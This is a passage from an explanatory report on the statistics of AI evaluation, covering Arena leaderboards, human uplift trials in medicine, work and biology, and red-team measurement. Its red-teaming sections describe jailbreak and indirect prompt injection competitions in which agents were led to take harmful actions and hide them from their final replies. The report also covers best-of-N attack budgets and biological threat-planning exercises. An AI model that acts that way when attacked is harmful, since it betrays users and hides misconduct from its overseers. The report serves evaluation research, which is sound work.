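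The ratings for Opus and Grok already include this adjustment, so it can't explain their reversal. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the approach to emotional tone after noticing that newer models had become more expressive. Arena found in August 2025 that the effects of style differed between web search and ordinary chat, and it went back to unadjusted ratings for search while it studied them.

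In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats with one model into contests between two, which introduced other biases. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena now corrects for both biases when it calculates its rankings. The new contests also have longer and harder prompts, which should reduce dilution.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

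Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. They used a fast approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and recalculated the ratings exactly. The approximation can miss smaller sets, so changing the top model may take even fewer votes than they found.

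| Arena and judges | Votes removed | All votes | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, people | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena, people | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, people | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, people | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

Two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places in Chatbot Arena. The runner-up had lost one vote to a model ranked 43rd and another to a model ranked 45th. Removing those two votes moved it into first place.

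Upsets have the most influence because the Bradley–Terry fit adjusts ratings according to how surprising each result is. Even so, one upset moves a rating very little. If a model has 5,000 votes, nearly all against equal opponents, removing a loss that had only a 5 percent chance raises its rating by about 0.13 points, while its confidence interval extends almost 10 points either way. Two votes can therefore change first place only when the top two models are practically tied, which the intervals would already have shown.

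Judging robustness by the share of votes that must be removed to change the ranking can also make a sound result look fragile. In a contest between two models with n votes, removing about 1.96√n of the leader's wins erases a lead that is just statistically significant. With 40,000 votes, that means removing 392, or slightly less than 1 percent. Huang and colleagues use 1 percent as a threshold for robustness, so a large arena could fail their test even though its first place is statistically well supported.

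Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench held up better than Chatbot Arena because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also had only six models, so a larger share of its votes affected first place. Its top two models were also further apart. In the first version of the analysis, which left out ties, the leader won 63 percent of its contests with the runner-up on MT-Bench and 55 percent on Chatbot Arena.

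In November 2025, Arena began showing a range of possible ranks beside each model's exact rank, though it didn't present the change as a reply to this research. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank depends on how many models have intervals entirely below its own. Two models whose rank ranges overlap count as tied.

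Interval-based rankings prevent readers from taking a near-tie for a clear win, but they can still be sensitive to small changes in the votes. Huang and colleagues found arenas where one model was the sole leader in such a ranking until a small share of votes was removed. Any rule with a cutoff has this problem when a model is close to the cutoff.

### Private tests and the best of many scores

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena before deciding which to publish. In 2025, researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton and MIT argued that this practice and others favored large companies, according to The Decoder. The researchers analyzed more than two million comparisons and identified 27 private models that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4.

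Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the winner's rating even if every model is equally good. With 1,000 votes per model, chance typically moves a rating by about 11 points, so the highest of 27 equally good models would score about 22 points too high on average. That error is almost as large as the gap between first and sixth place on the November 2026 leaderboard.

Arena replied that the effect is small and temporary. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the researchers' figure of 100 points or more came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena's estimate is plausible, since the calculation for 50 equal models with 3,000 votes each gives about 14 points. The error shrinks as new votes come in, and halves once a model has as many new votes as it had in testing. But 11 points is more than the gap between first and second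 place in November, so the exact order at the top can be wrong for a while.

The two sides also disagreed about other evidence. The researchers submitted identical models and got different scores, 1,069 and 1,054. Arena pointed out that the scores' intervals, roughly 20 points or more either way, overlapped. The researchers also reported that training on Arena data could improve performance by 112 percent, but they measured this on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a model, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain in people's votes.

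Arena said any developer may test as many models as its capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. This answers the accusation that Arena had a secret rule, but a company with more models to test still gets more chances at a lucky score. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

Collecting new votes doesn't correct for a model tailored to voters' tastes. Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customized for human preference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena updated its policies. Such a model may win more votes, so its rating accurately measures preference, but the rating is a poor guide to the standard version of the model or to abilities that voters can't easily see.

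### What arenas separate well

Arenas are good at detecting large differences in how much people like models' answers to everyday requests. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Granite 4.1 8B, a small model, by 222 points. That gap predicts a win rate of 78 percent, which about 33 direct votes would be enough to detect. Half of the well-sampled pairs in Lee's study were at least that easy to separate.

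With tens of thousands of votes per model, an arena can also detect much smaller differences in average preference, down to a few points. This is useful to a company choosing a model for a general chat service, because its customers' requests probably resemble those of Arena's visitors. Visitors also keep writing new prompts, so a developer can't raise a model's rating just by having it memorize a fixed set of answers. For specialized work, the hard, expert and occupational rankings are a better starting point if they contain enough votes on the models being compared.

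## Studies in which people use the model

Some evaluations score what a person achieves with a model's help. A typical study gives some participants a model, limits the others to ordinary internet search, and compares the two groups' performance. Researchers call the difference uplift, which most commonly means a change in human performance that comes from access to AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Uplift compares having a model with not having one, so researchers need a separate comparison to show that one model helps people more than another.

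These studies come closer to real use than benchmarks. But the outcome also depends on what people tell the model, how much of its reply they understand and what they do with it, and any of these can hide a difference between two models.

### How users narrow the gap

Suppose a share t of users give the model the information it needs. The model then gives good advice with probability m, and a share u of users follow it. Everyone else succeeds at the rate b that they would reach without help. The overall success rate is

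tum + (1 − tum)b

and two models whose m differs by Δ produce success rates that differ by tu(1 − b)Δ.

If half of users give enough information, half follow good advice and 40 percent would succeed anyway, then tu(1 − b) is 0.15. Two models that give good advice 70 and 90 percent of the time lead to success rates of 50.5 and 53.5 percent. By the earlier sample-size rule, telling them apart takes about 79 questions per model if the models work alone, but about 5,800 users per model if people use them. The formula assumes that bad advice does no harm. If users follow bad advice over their own better judgment, the weaker model does more harm and the gap is somewhat wider.

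Real studies are much smaller than this. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two groups, each scored once as pass or fail, a study can reliably detect a difference in pass rates only if it is about 30 percentage points or more.

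### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Participants chose from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors supplied the lists of relevant conditions.

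The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
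| Right course of action, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Relevant condition named, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The differences in the first row disappeared when people used the models. Participants chose the right course of action in about 43 percent of cases overall, and no group using a model differed significantly from the control group. The three groups with models named a relevant condition less often than the control group, and none did so in more than 34.5 percent of cases.

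Bean and colleagues compared each model's users with the control group, not with each other. Their test statistics for the course of action imply that each group of users scored within about 2 points of the control group, and that no two of these groups were more than about 3 points apart. Without users, GPT-4o and Llama 3 had scored 16 points apart. The margin of error on a gap between two groups of this size is about 6 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but most of the 16-point gap did not appear in the users' scores.

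Some information was lost when users talked to the models. The models named a relevant medical condition in about 95 percent of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only about 69 percent of conversations with users. Bean and colleagues read 30 of these conversations. In 16, the user began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. When two people described almost the same symptoms of a brain hemorrhage to GPT-4o, it advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

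The other large loss came after the model had mentioned a correct condition. At most about half as many users listed a correct condition in their final answer as had seen the model mention one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 39 percent were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

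When tested alone, Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming relevant conditions, but it mentioned one most often in conversations with people. The margins of error are too wide to show that the ranking reversed. Still, a model that is better at getting information from people could plausibly outperform one with more medical knowledge. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks miss this skill because they supply cases with the information already gathered. It cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the diagnosis that was eventually accepted in 66 cases using only the referral letter and the patient's history.

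Simulated patients did not reproduce the results from human participants, though they would be much cheaper to use. When GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, it chose the right course of action 57 percent of the time and named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time. Its score on a scenario only weakly predicted how often people chose the right course of action, and did not predict how often they named a relevant condition. Scores on multiple-choice questions from medical exams predicted people's performance no better. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20 percent of its users handled the matching scenario correctly.

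The three models date from 2024, and the participants only imagined being ill. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models would help users more or just widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it.

### Thirteen models in the hands of professionals

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested this on a much wider range of models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their jobs, each with one of 13 models or with none. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7.

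On analysis and writing tasks, models working alone scored about half a grade higher for every tenfold increase in training computation, and the best scored above 6. People without a model averaged 3.5, and people with one averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. Users of weak models improved on drafts that scored 3.3 to 3.7, while users of the strongest models turned drafts that scored 5 to 6 into work that scored about 4.3.

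People with newer models finished sooner, so they got some of the benefit of better models as saved time. Across all the tasks, each additional year of model progress cut the time taken by about 8 percent. An evaluator who looked only at these grades would have missed this and concluded that the 13 models were equally useful. The evidence for the time savings is weaker than the evidence on model quality, because the trend by release date was only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04) and the trend by training computation was not significant.

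The payment scheme may have encouraged people to use the model to save time rather than to improve their work. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, but nothing extra for a 6 or 7. This doesn't explain why they made the best drafts worse, because someone who submitted the strongest model's work unchanged would probably have earned the bonus.

Differences in quality between models can still show when people use them. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 300 professional translators worked with one of 13 models or with none. For every tenfold increase in the model's training computation, the translators worked 12.3 percent faster and their grades rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. The differences probably remained because translation leaves little room for the losses in the medical study.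 The source text contains nearly everything the model needs, and a good translation is usable as it stands.

The translation study also shows how to detect a difference too small to see between two models. The gain from a tenfold increase in computation was 0.25 points, or 0.18 standard deviations, so telling two such models apart would take about 650 graded translations from each. The study had only about 100 per model, but it found the effect by fitting a trend through all 13 models, which uses every translation at once.

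The choice of participants also mattered. A tenfold increase in computation saved the slower translators 21.1 percent of their time and the faster ones 4.9 percent. The models would have been much harder to tell apart by speed in a study that recruited only the most skilled translators.

### A trial that was too hard

Uplift studies matter most for safety when they test whether a model could help an untrained person do something dangerous. The research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants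 worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modeled a biological workflow. The staff who scored the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

Three of the tasks made up the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent).

This is a floor effect, because nearly everyone in both groups failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 percent. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. By the sample-size rule, detecting a doubling with 90 percent power would take about 530 people per group.

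Comparing two models this way would be harder still. If 10 percent of people succeeded with one model and 12.4 percent with another, a study would need about 3,600 people per model to detect the difference. The trial didn't try to compare models. Participants could switch between them, and they gained access to new ones, including GPT-5, as developers released them. The trial therefore measured the value of having all the leading models of mid-2025 together.

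Measures of partial progress were more informative. On the easiest of the three main tasks, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but people with models also finished about six days sooner, which was significant. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps aren't independent, since anyone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps. Using a statistical model that accounted for how far each person got, the researchers estimated the probability that the AI models helped at between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

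After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also analyzed all five tasks together. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

A trial can also be too easy. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly completed the procedure, which left little room for a model to help. The study likewise recommends measuring success at several points during the procedure.

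### What METR learned from the trial

A METR post by someone who helped run the trial argues that careful trials take too long to fit into the few days or weeks between training a model and releasing it. Developers launched four new leading models while this trial was running. The post proposes running separate trials about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmarks can be trusted. This works only if a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release.

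The second lesson is that skilled staff are scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's cost estimate for one leading biology benchmark. The other lessons are that studies of expert teams will be much harder to run, that trials have their own weaknesses, and that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

METR adds that giving participants another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited them. That is true of the practical work, but each additional model also needs enough participants to show a difference, which the calculation above suggests could be thousands. Adding a model after the study is harder still. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that an uplift study, unlike a benchmark, needs new participants each time.

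### Large uplift on computer-based tasks

A study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio got a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers report that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5 percent with only the internet and just over 17 percent with models, or about 3.4 times as high.

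The internet group's 5 percent is close to the 6.6 percent in the Active Site trial, so a low score without AI doesn't by itself hide uplift. Uplift shows only if the models can help people score above that low level. On a computer-based task, the model's answer can be the finished product, and 80.5 percent of participants with models asked for direct answers. In a laboratory, a person still has to carry out the advice by hand.

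The format failed to show uplift on two tasks. On one, both groups scored zero. On the other, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. The internet group scored 58 percent and the group with models scored 53 percent, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed much of the advantage a model would have given.

The study did not test the models separately, because participants could use any of several models and compare their answers. Even the most popular, Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled only a third of the messages. Grouping participants afterwards by preferred model wouldn't solve this, because people who choose different models may differ in skill.

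Models working alone often beat the novices who used them. On one test of laboratory knowledge, the models scored 49 percent and assisted novices scored 25 percent. The assisted novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 28 percent against the best model's 21 percent, but a few participants had found some of the questions online. The written benchmarks also relied on only ten people, so the results are better evidence about these tasks than about novices in general.

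### Insensitive format or no real difference?

If the users of two models do equally well, three more measurements help show whether the study was too insensitive to detect a difference or the better model didn't help people more.

| Added measurement | If the models differ on it | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Each model alone on the same tasks | A difference exists, but it is lost between model and outcome | The models may be equally good at these tasks |
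| Partial progress and time taken | The final outcome was too coarse, too easy or too hard | The difference probably did not reach the users |
| Results with trained users | Lack of skill was hiding the difference | The obstacle is more likely the task or the way the model communicates |

In the medical study, the models performed differently when tested without users, and the sample was large enough to detect most of that difference if it had persisted when people used the models. The best explanation is that the difference did not carry over to the users' results. In Merali's study of professionals, the same explanation fits the results for quality but not those for time. Too few people succeeded in the Active Site trial to tell whether it also applies to that trial's main outcome.

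Training is the least tested of the three. Active Site gave everyone a four-hour course on using language models, yet 40 percent of the group with models never uploaded an image for a model to analyze. People who used the models more did not succeed more often on the easiest main task. This could mean that skill with AI doesn't matter much, or that people use a model most when they are struggling. A study could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning both the model and the amount of training, which none of these studies did.

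Evaluators also have to keep the groups separate. If a fifth of the people assigned to a weaker model secretly use the stronger one, the expected gap shrinks by a fifth. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that developers sometimes change a model during a study without notice. One researcher saw the same model start refusing more requests. Fixing the model version and recording usage would reduce both problems.

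Even a correct finding of no difference applies only to people with the participants' present skills. One of the interviewed researchers distinguished between how well people use AI now and how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. A company choosing an assistant for its current staff may need to know only how well people use AI now. A developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know how well people will use it later, and METR warns that trials may underestimate this because many participants are slow to learn how to use AI well. For the developer's decision, the model's score when it works alone and the most skilled users' results are better guides than the average participant's results.

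## Red-team exercises

In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to get forbidden output from a model, and evaluators usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This rate depends on the testers as much as on the model. Suppose the probability that an attempt succeeds follows the curve from item response theory with a = 1, with the testers' skill s in place of ability and the model's robustness r (its resistance to attack) in place of difficulty. The table compares a fragile model (r = 0) with a more robust one (r = 1), using the earlier sample-size rule.

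| Testers' skill s | Success against the fragile and the robust model | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% and 0.7% | about 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 62% and 38% | about 80 |
| 5 | 99.3% and 98.2% | about 2,000 |

Weak testers nearly always fail, so the fragile model looks about as safe as the robust one. Very strong testers break both.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found a similar curve when language models attacked each other in more than 600 pairings. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge test. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than its attacker. Four older Llama models were much more robust than expected from their scores, so safety training matters too.

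The researchers forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve. A developer who uses the same testers every year may then see the testers' success rate fall and attribute the drop to better safeguards, when the testers have just not kept up with the models.

### An early exercise with crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) reports 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four types: a plain model, one instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that generated 16 replies and discarded the most harmful, and one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers assigned models at random, and the crowdworkers didn't know which one they were attacking.

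After each conversation, the crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4. A separate model scored how harmless the replies were. By that automated score, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference for the other three types. The crowdworkers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type.

The RLHF result is weaker than it appears, because training had rewarded those models for high harmlessness scores, and larger models may partly have learned to produce what the scorer rates highly. But the crowdworkers' ratings may have been too noisy to reveal a real trend. When three reviewers rated a sample of the attacks, their agreement with each other and the original crowdworker was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

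The testers also differed greatly in skill and effort. About 50 of them made 80 percent of the attacks. Adjusting for the most prolific testers, and for the most and least effective ones, didn't change the main results. In a smaller exercise, though, one unusually good tester could easily determine which model looks worse.

### The attempt budget

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

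1 − (1 − p)^K

The table compares two models with success rates of 2 and 10 percent per attempt. Evaluators make a set number of attempts at each forbidden request and record only whether any attempt succeeded.

| Attempts per request | Requests with at least one success | Requests needed per model | Total attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% and 10% | about 180 | about 180 |
| 10 | 18% and 65% | about 18 | about 180 |
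| 100 | 87% and nearly 100% | about 69 | about 6,900 |
| 1,000 | both nearly 100% | about 6 billion | about 6 trillion |

Ten attempts per request spread the models' scores far apart, although the total amount of testing stays the same. A ceiling effect appears by 100 attempts, and by 1,000 the models are practically indistinguishable.

Evaluators can avoid this ceiling by recording how many attempts each success took. Half of the requests succeed within 7 attempts on the more fragile model and within 35 on the other. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes measuring the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate, and predicts that number from a smaller test. When the method errs, it tends to underestimate the success rate for large numbers of attempts, which would make a model look safer than it is.

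Making too few attempts per request can hide differences between models. Suppose one model has a 10 percent chance of giving in to any harmful request on each attempt, while another always gives in to a tenth of the requests and never to the rest. With one attempt per request, red-teamers succeed on about 10 percent of requests against either model. With 100 attempts per request, they succeed at least once on nearly every request against the first model, but still on only 10 percent against the second.

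Real attempts are rarely independent. Near-copies of a failed attempt will often fail too, while testers who learn from their failures may improve. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore warns that a curve of success against the number of attempts depends on the attack method and the judge as well as the model. It recommends reporting results both per attempt and for the whole budget.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1 percent of harmless replies as successes, a model that never produces anything harmful will appear to comply with 63 percent of requests after 100 attempts each. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2 on 50 undisguised harmful requests. With one response per request, none of its three scoring methods found any successes. With 100 responses, a method that only looks for refusal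 phrases gave a 100 percent success rate, and a model judge gave 50 percent. Some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject, so the 100 percent figure is too high. The 50 percent figure may also be too high, since the researchers had not measured that judge's error rate.

### Public competitions

Recent exercises are much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to violate their policies. All 22 models failed repeatedly on each of the 44 target behaviors. The organizers then built a benchmark from successful attacks. Models failed on 20 to 60 percent of the behaviors with one attempt per behavior, but most failed on nearly all of them with ten, which hid most of the differences between models.

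*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 13 models. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful that the agent didn't reveal in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 136 attempts per model would be enough to detect that gap, and the competition averaged nearly 21,000. But every model failed at least once. Even at a 0.5 percent success rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one success.

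The organizers hid the models' names, and most models faced a similar number of attackers. But participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. Small gaps between models may therefore reflect who attacked them and in which scenarios.

In both competitions, robustness was only weakly linked to general capability, whereas Panfilov and colleagues found a stronger link. The competitors were people, many of them skilled, attacking leading models from companies that train for safety in different ways. Panfilov and colleagues included much weaker models as both attackers and targets, which would make the effect of capability easier to see. Either way, equal robustness in a red-team exercise is weak evidence that two models are equally capable.

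### When success rates are comparable

The NeurIPS paper *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. In practice, the rates must be based on the same goals, the same number of allowed attempts and the same rule for success. The researchers liken breaking either condition to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

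Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two attack methods on the same model, with success rates of 89 and 31 percent. The first method generated 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success, while the second generated only one response. If each response had a 1 percent chance of success, 392 of them would include at least one success 98 percent of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment, the success rate for single responses stayed near 20 percent under most of the first method's settings, so much of that method's advantage came from generating more responses.

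The same mistake could make one model look more fragile than another, and it can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attack methods on one model. The method that led by 32 points trailed by 50 after they changed the number and arrangement of attempts. They changed both at once, so the result doesn't show how much the number of attempts alone mattered.

Using the same goals doesn't help if the goals are badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, on which models had "failed" 31 to 52 percent of the time without any attack. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of ten requests about political activities clearly called for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. A model that answers the others isn't necessarily unsafe, and a high rate of such answers leaves less room to detect real differences.

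Red-team exercises also differ in what they count as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. It also applied eight automated scoring methods to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models.

| Scoring method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
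|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 2 and Llama 3 were about equally vulnerable according to the human labels. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look worse, mainly because it missed misinformation from Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look worse, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned weapons. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The human labels came from one person, so they aren't definitive, but the other six methods also put the models within one point of each other.

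Like other judges, those used in red-teaming can have good overall accuracy and still show a false difference between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge that is 80 percent accurate on each of two equally vulnerable models gives failure rates of 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other.

### Two threat-planning exercises from 2024

Most red-team exercises end once the model produces a forbidden output. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, they rarely compare the result with what the testers could have achieved with ordinary tools such as web search. Two early exercises on biological threats included that comparison, but they tested only written plans and answers, unlike the laboratory trials in the previous section.

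The research organization RAND published the first of these exercises in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three people had seven weeks to plan a hypothetical attack in one of four scenarios. Four teams could use only the internet, and the other eight could also use one of two language models. Experts in biology and security rated the plans from 1 to 9.

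Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one, a difference that was far from significant (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues say their sample could have detected a difference of about 1 point. But their figures imply a margin of error of about that size, so a true difference of 1 point would have reached significance only about half the time. They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. But the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of teams, so reducing it from 1 point to 0.22 would take about 20 times as many.

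The exercise was even worse at distinguishing the two models. Their teams averaged 3.64 and 2.96, but with four teams per model, the 0.68 gap is uncertain by nearly 2 points either way.

Differences between teams were much larger. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with unusual mixes of experience, all of which had access to a model and worked on the same scenario. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. A team with extensive experience of language models scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. It seems to have succeeded mostly by reading published research carefully, not by using the model. Its score may also be somewhat inflated, because fewer experts rated its plan and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores.

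Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the language models of summer 2023. No plan in the exercise was good enough to carry out, but their data can't establish that conclusion, and they acknowledge that the results don't disprove the risk. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, so the exercise tested its safeguards as well as its knowledge.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the second exercise, which tested 100 individuals instead of teams. Half were biology experts and half were students, and half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. They had up to five hours for five research tasks, and experts graded their answers from 1 to 10. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students.

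Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, but according to a footnote, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if accuracy had been the only measure. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that such strict corrections can hide real risks and recommends reporting results with and without them.

OpenAI acknowledges that its study could detect only very large effects. With 25 people per group, a study needs a true difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations to have 90 percent power, even before any correction. The larger gain among experts is also hard to interpret, because they used a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one.

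Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both exercises were too limited for their findings to be conclusive. That criticism is fair, so the RAND result is weak evidence of safety and the OpenAI result is weak evidence of a modest risk.

### Finding flaws instead of ranking models

Red-teaming is much better suited to finding flaws. Chouldechova and colleagues note that many exercises serve as an "existence proof" and aren't meant to measure anything. One confirmed success shows that a model can fail in a particular way, regardless of the budget or how unusual the tester was. Developers can then investigate the cause and train the model to avoid it. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, gave developers the successful attacks on their own models.

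Ranking models requires comparable testers who divide their effort evenly between the models. An exercise meant to find flaws should instead recruit varied specialists and let them pursue whatever looks promising, even if they spend most of their time on one model. Their success rates won't be comparable across models, but they will probably find more flaws.

Failing to find a flaw is much weaker evidence. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks involving computer code among their nearly 39,000, although the models had learned from code, and their own informal testing found a type of successful attack that was missing from the published data. Even when testers do try an attack, repeated failure sets only a loose limit on its success rate. If 300 independent attempts all fail, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that testers of that skill would succeed in less than about 1 percent of attempts.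 At a rate of 1 percent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a more skilled attacker may do better.

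## How to test a format before trusting its results

Before using a format on unfamiliar models, evaluators can run it on models already known to differ in strength. This known-groups check is the most direct way to test whether differences in capability show up in the scores. The other steps below help explain why a format failed the check, or catch problems that a successful check can hide.

| Step | What it detects | What it misses |
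|---|---|---|
| 1. Known-groups check | Scores that barely change with capability at the level tested | Flat stretches at other levels, and gaps that come from an irrelevant quality |
| 2. Same model under two names | Bias from order, timing or labels, and margins of error that are too narrow | Insensitivity, because a format that gives every model the same score passes |
| 3. Empty-answer baseline | Points that a model can earn without any ability | Judges who reject empty answers but accept plausible wrong ones |
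| 4. Pilot | The amount of noise and the rough size of large gaps | Small gaps |
| 5. Item analysis | Items that every model solves or fails, and many wrong answer keys | Mistakes that most strong models share |
| 6. Split-half agreement | Rankings that depend on which items the evaluators happened to choose | Consistent errors, such as a preference for long answers |
| 7. Smallest detectable difference | Studies that are too small | Whether the score measures the right capability |

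### Choosing models known to differ

The known models should be about as capable as the models the evaluators want to compare. *STEM* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for eight sizes of the Qwen3 model. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the two smallest scored 59.6 and 75.4 percent, a gap that takes about 180 questions per model to detect. The models with 14 and 235 billion parameters scored 92.5 and 94.4 percent, a gap that takes about 3,600 questions per model to detect, more than the test contains. These two models do differ, since they scored 61.0 and 68.2 percent on the much larger MMLU-Pro. A developer who checked GSM8K with only the smallest models would wrongly conclude that it could also separate the largest.

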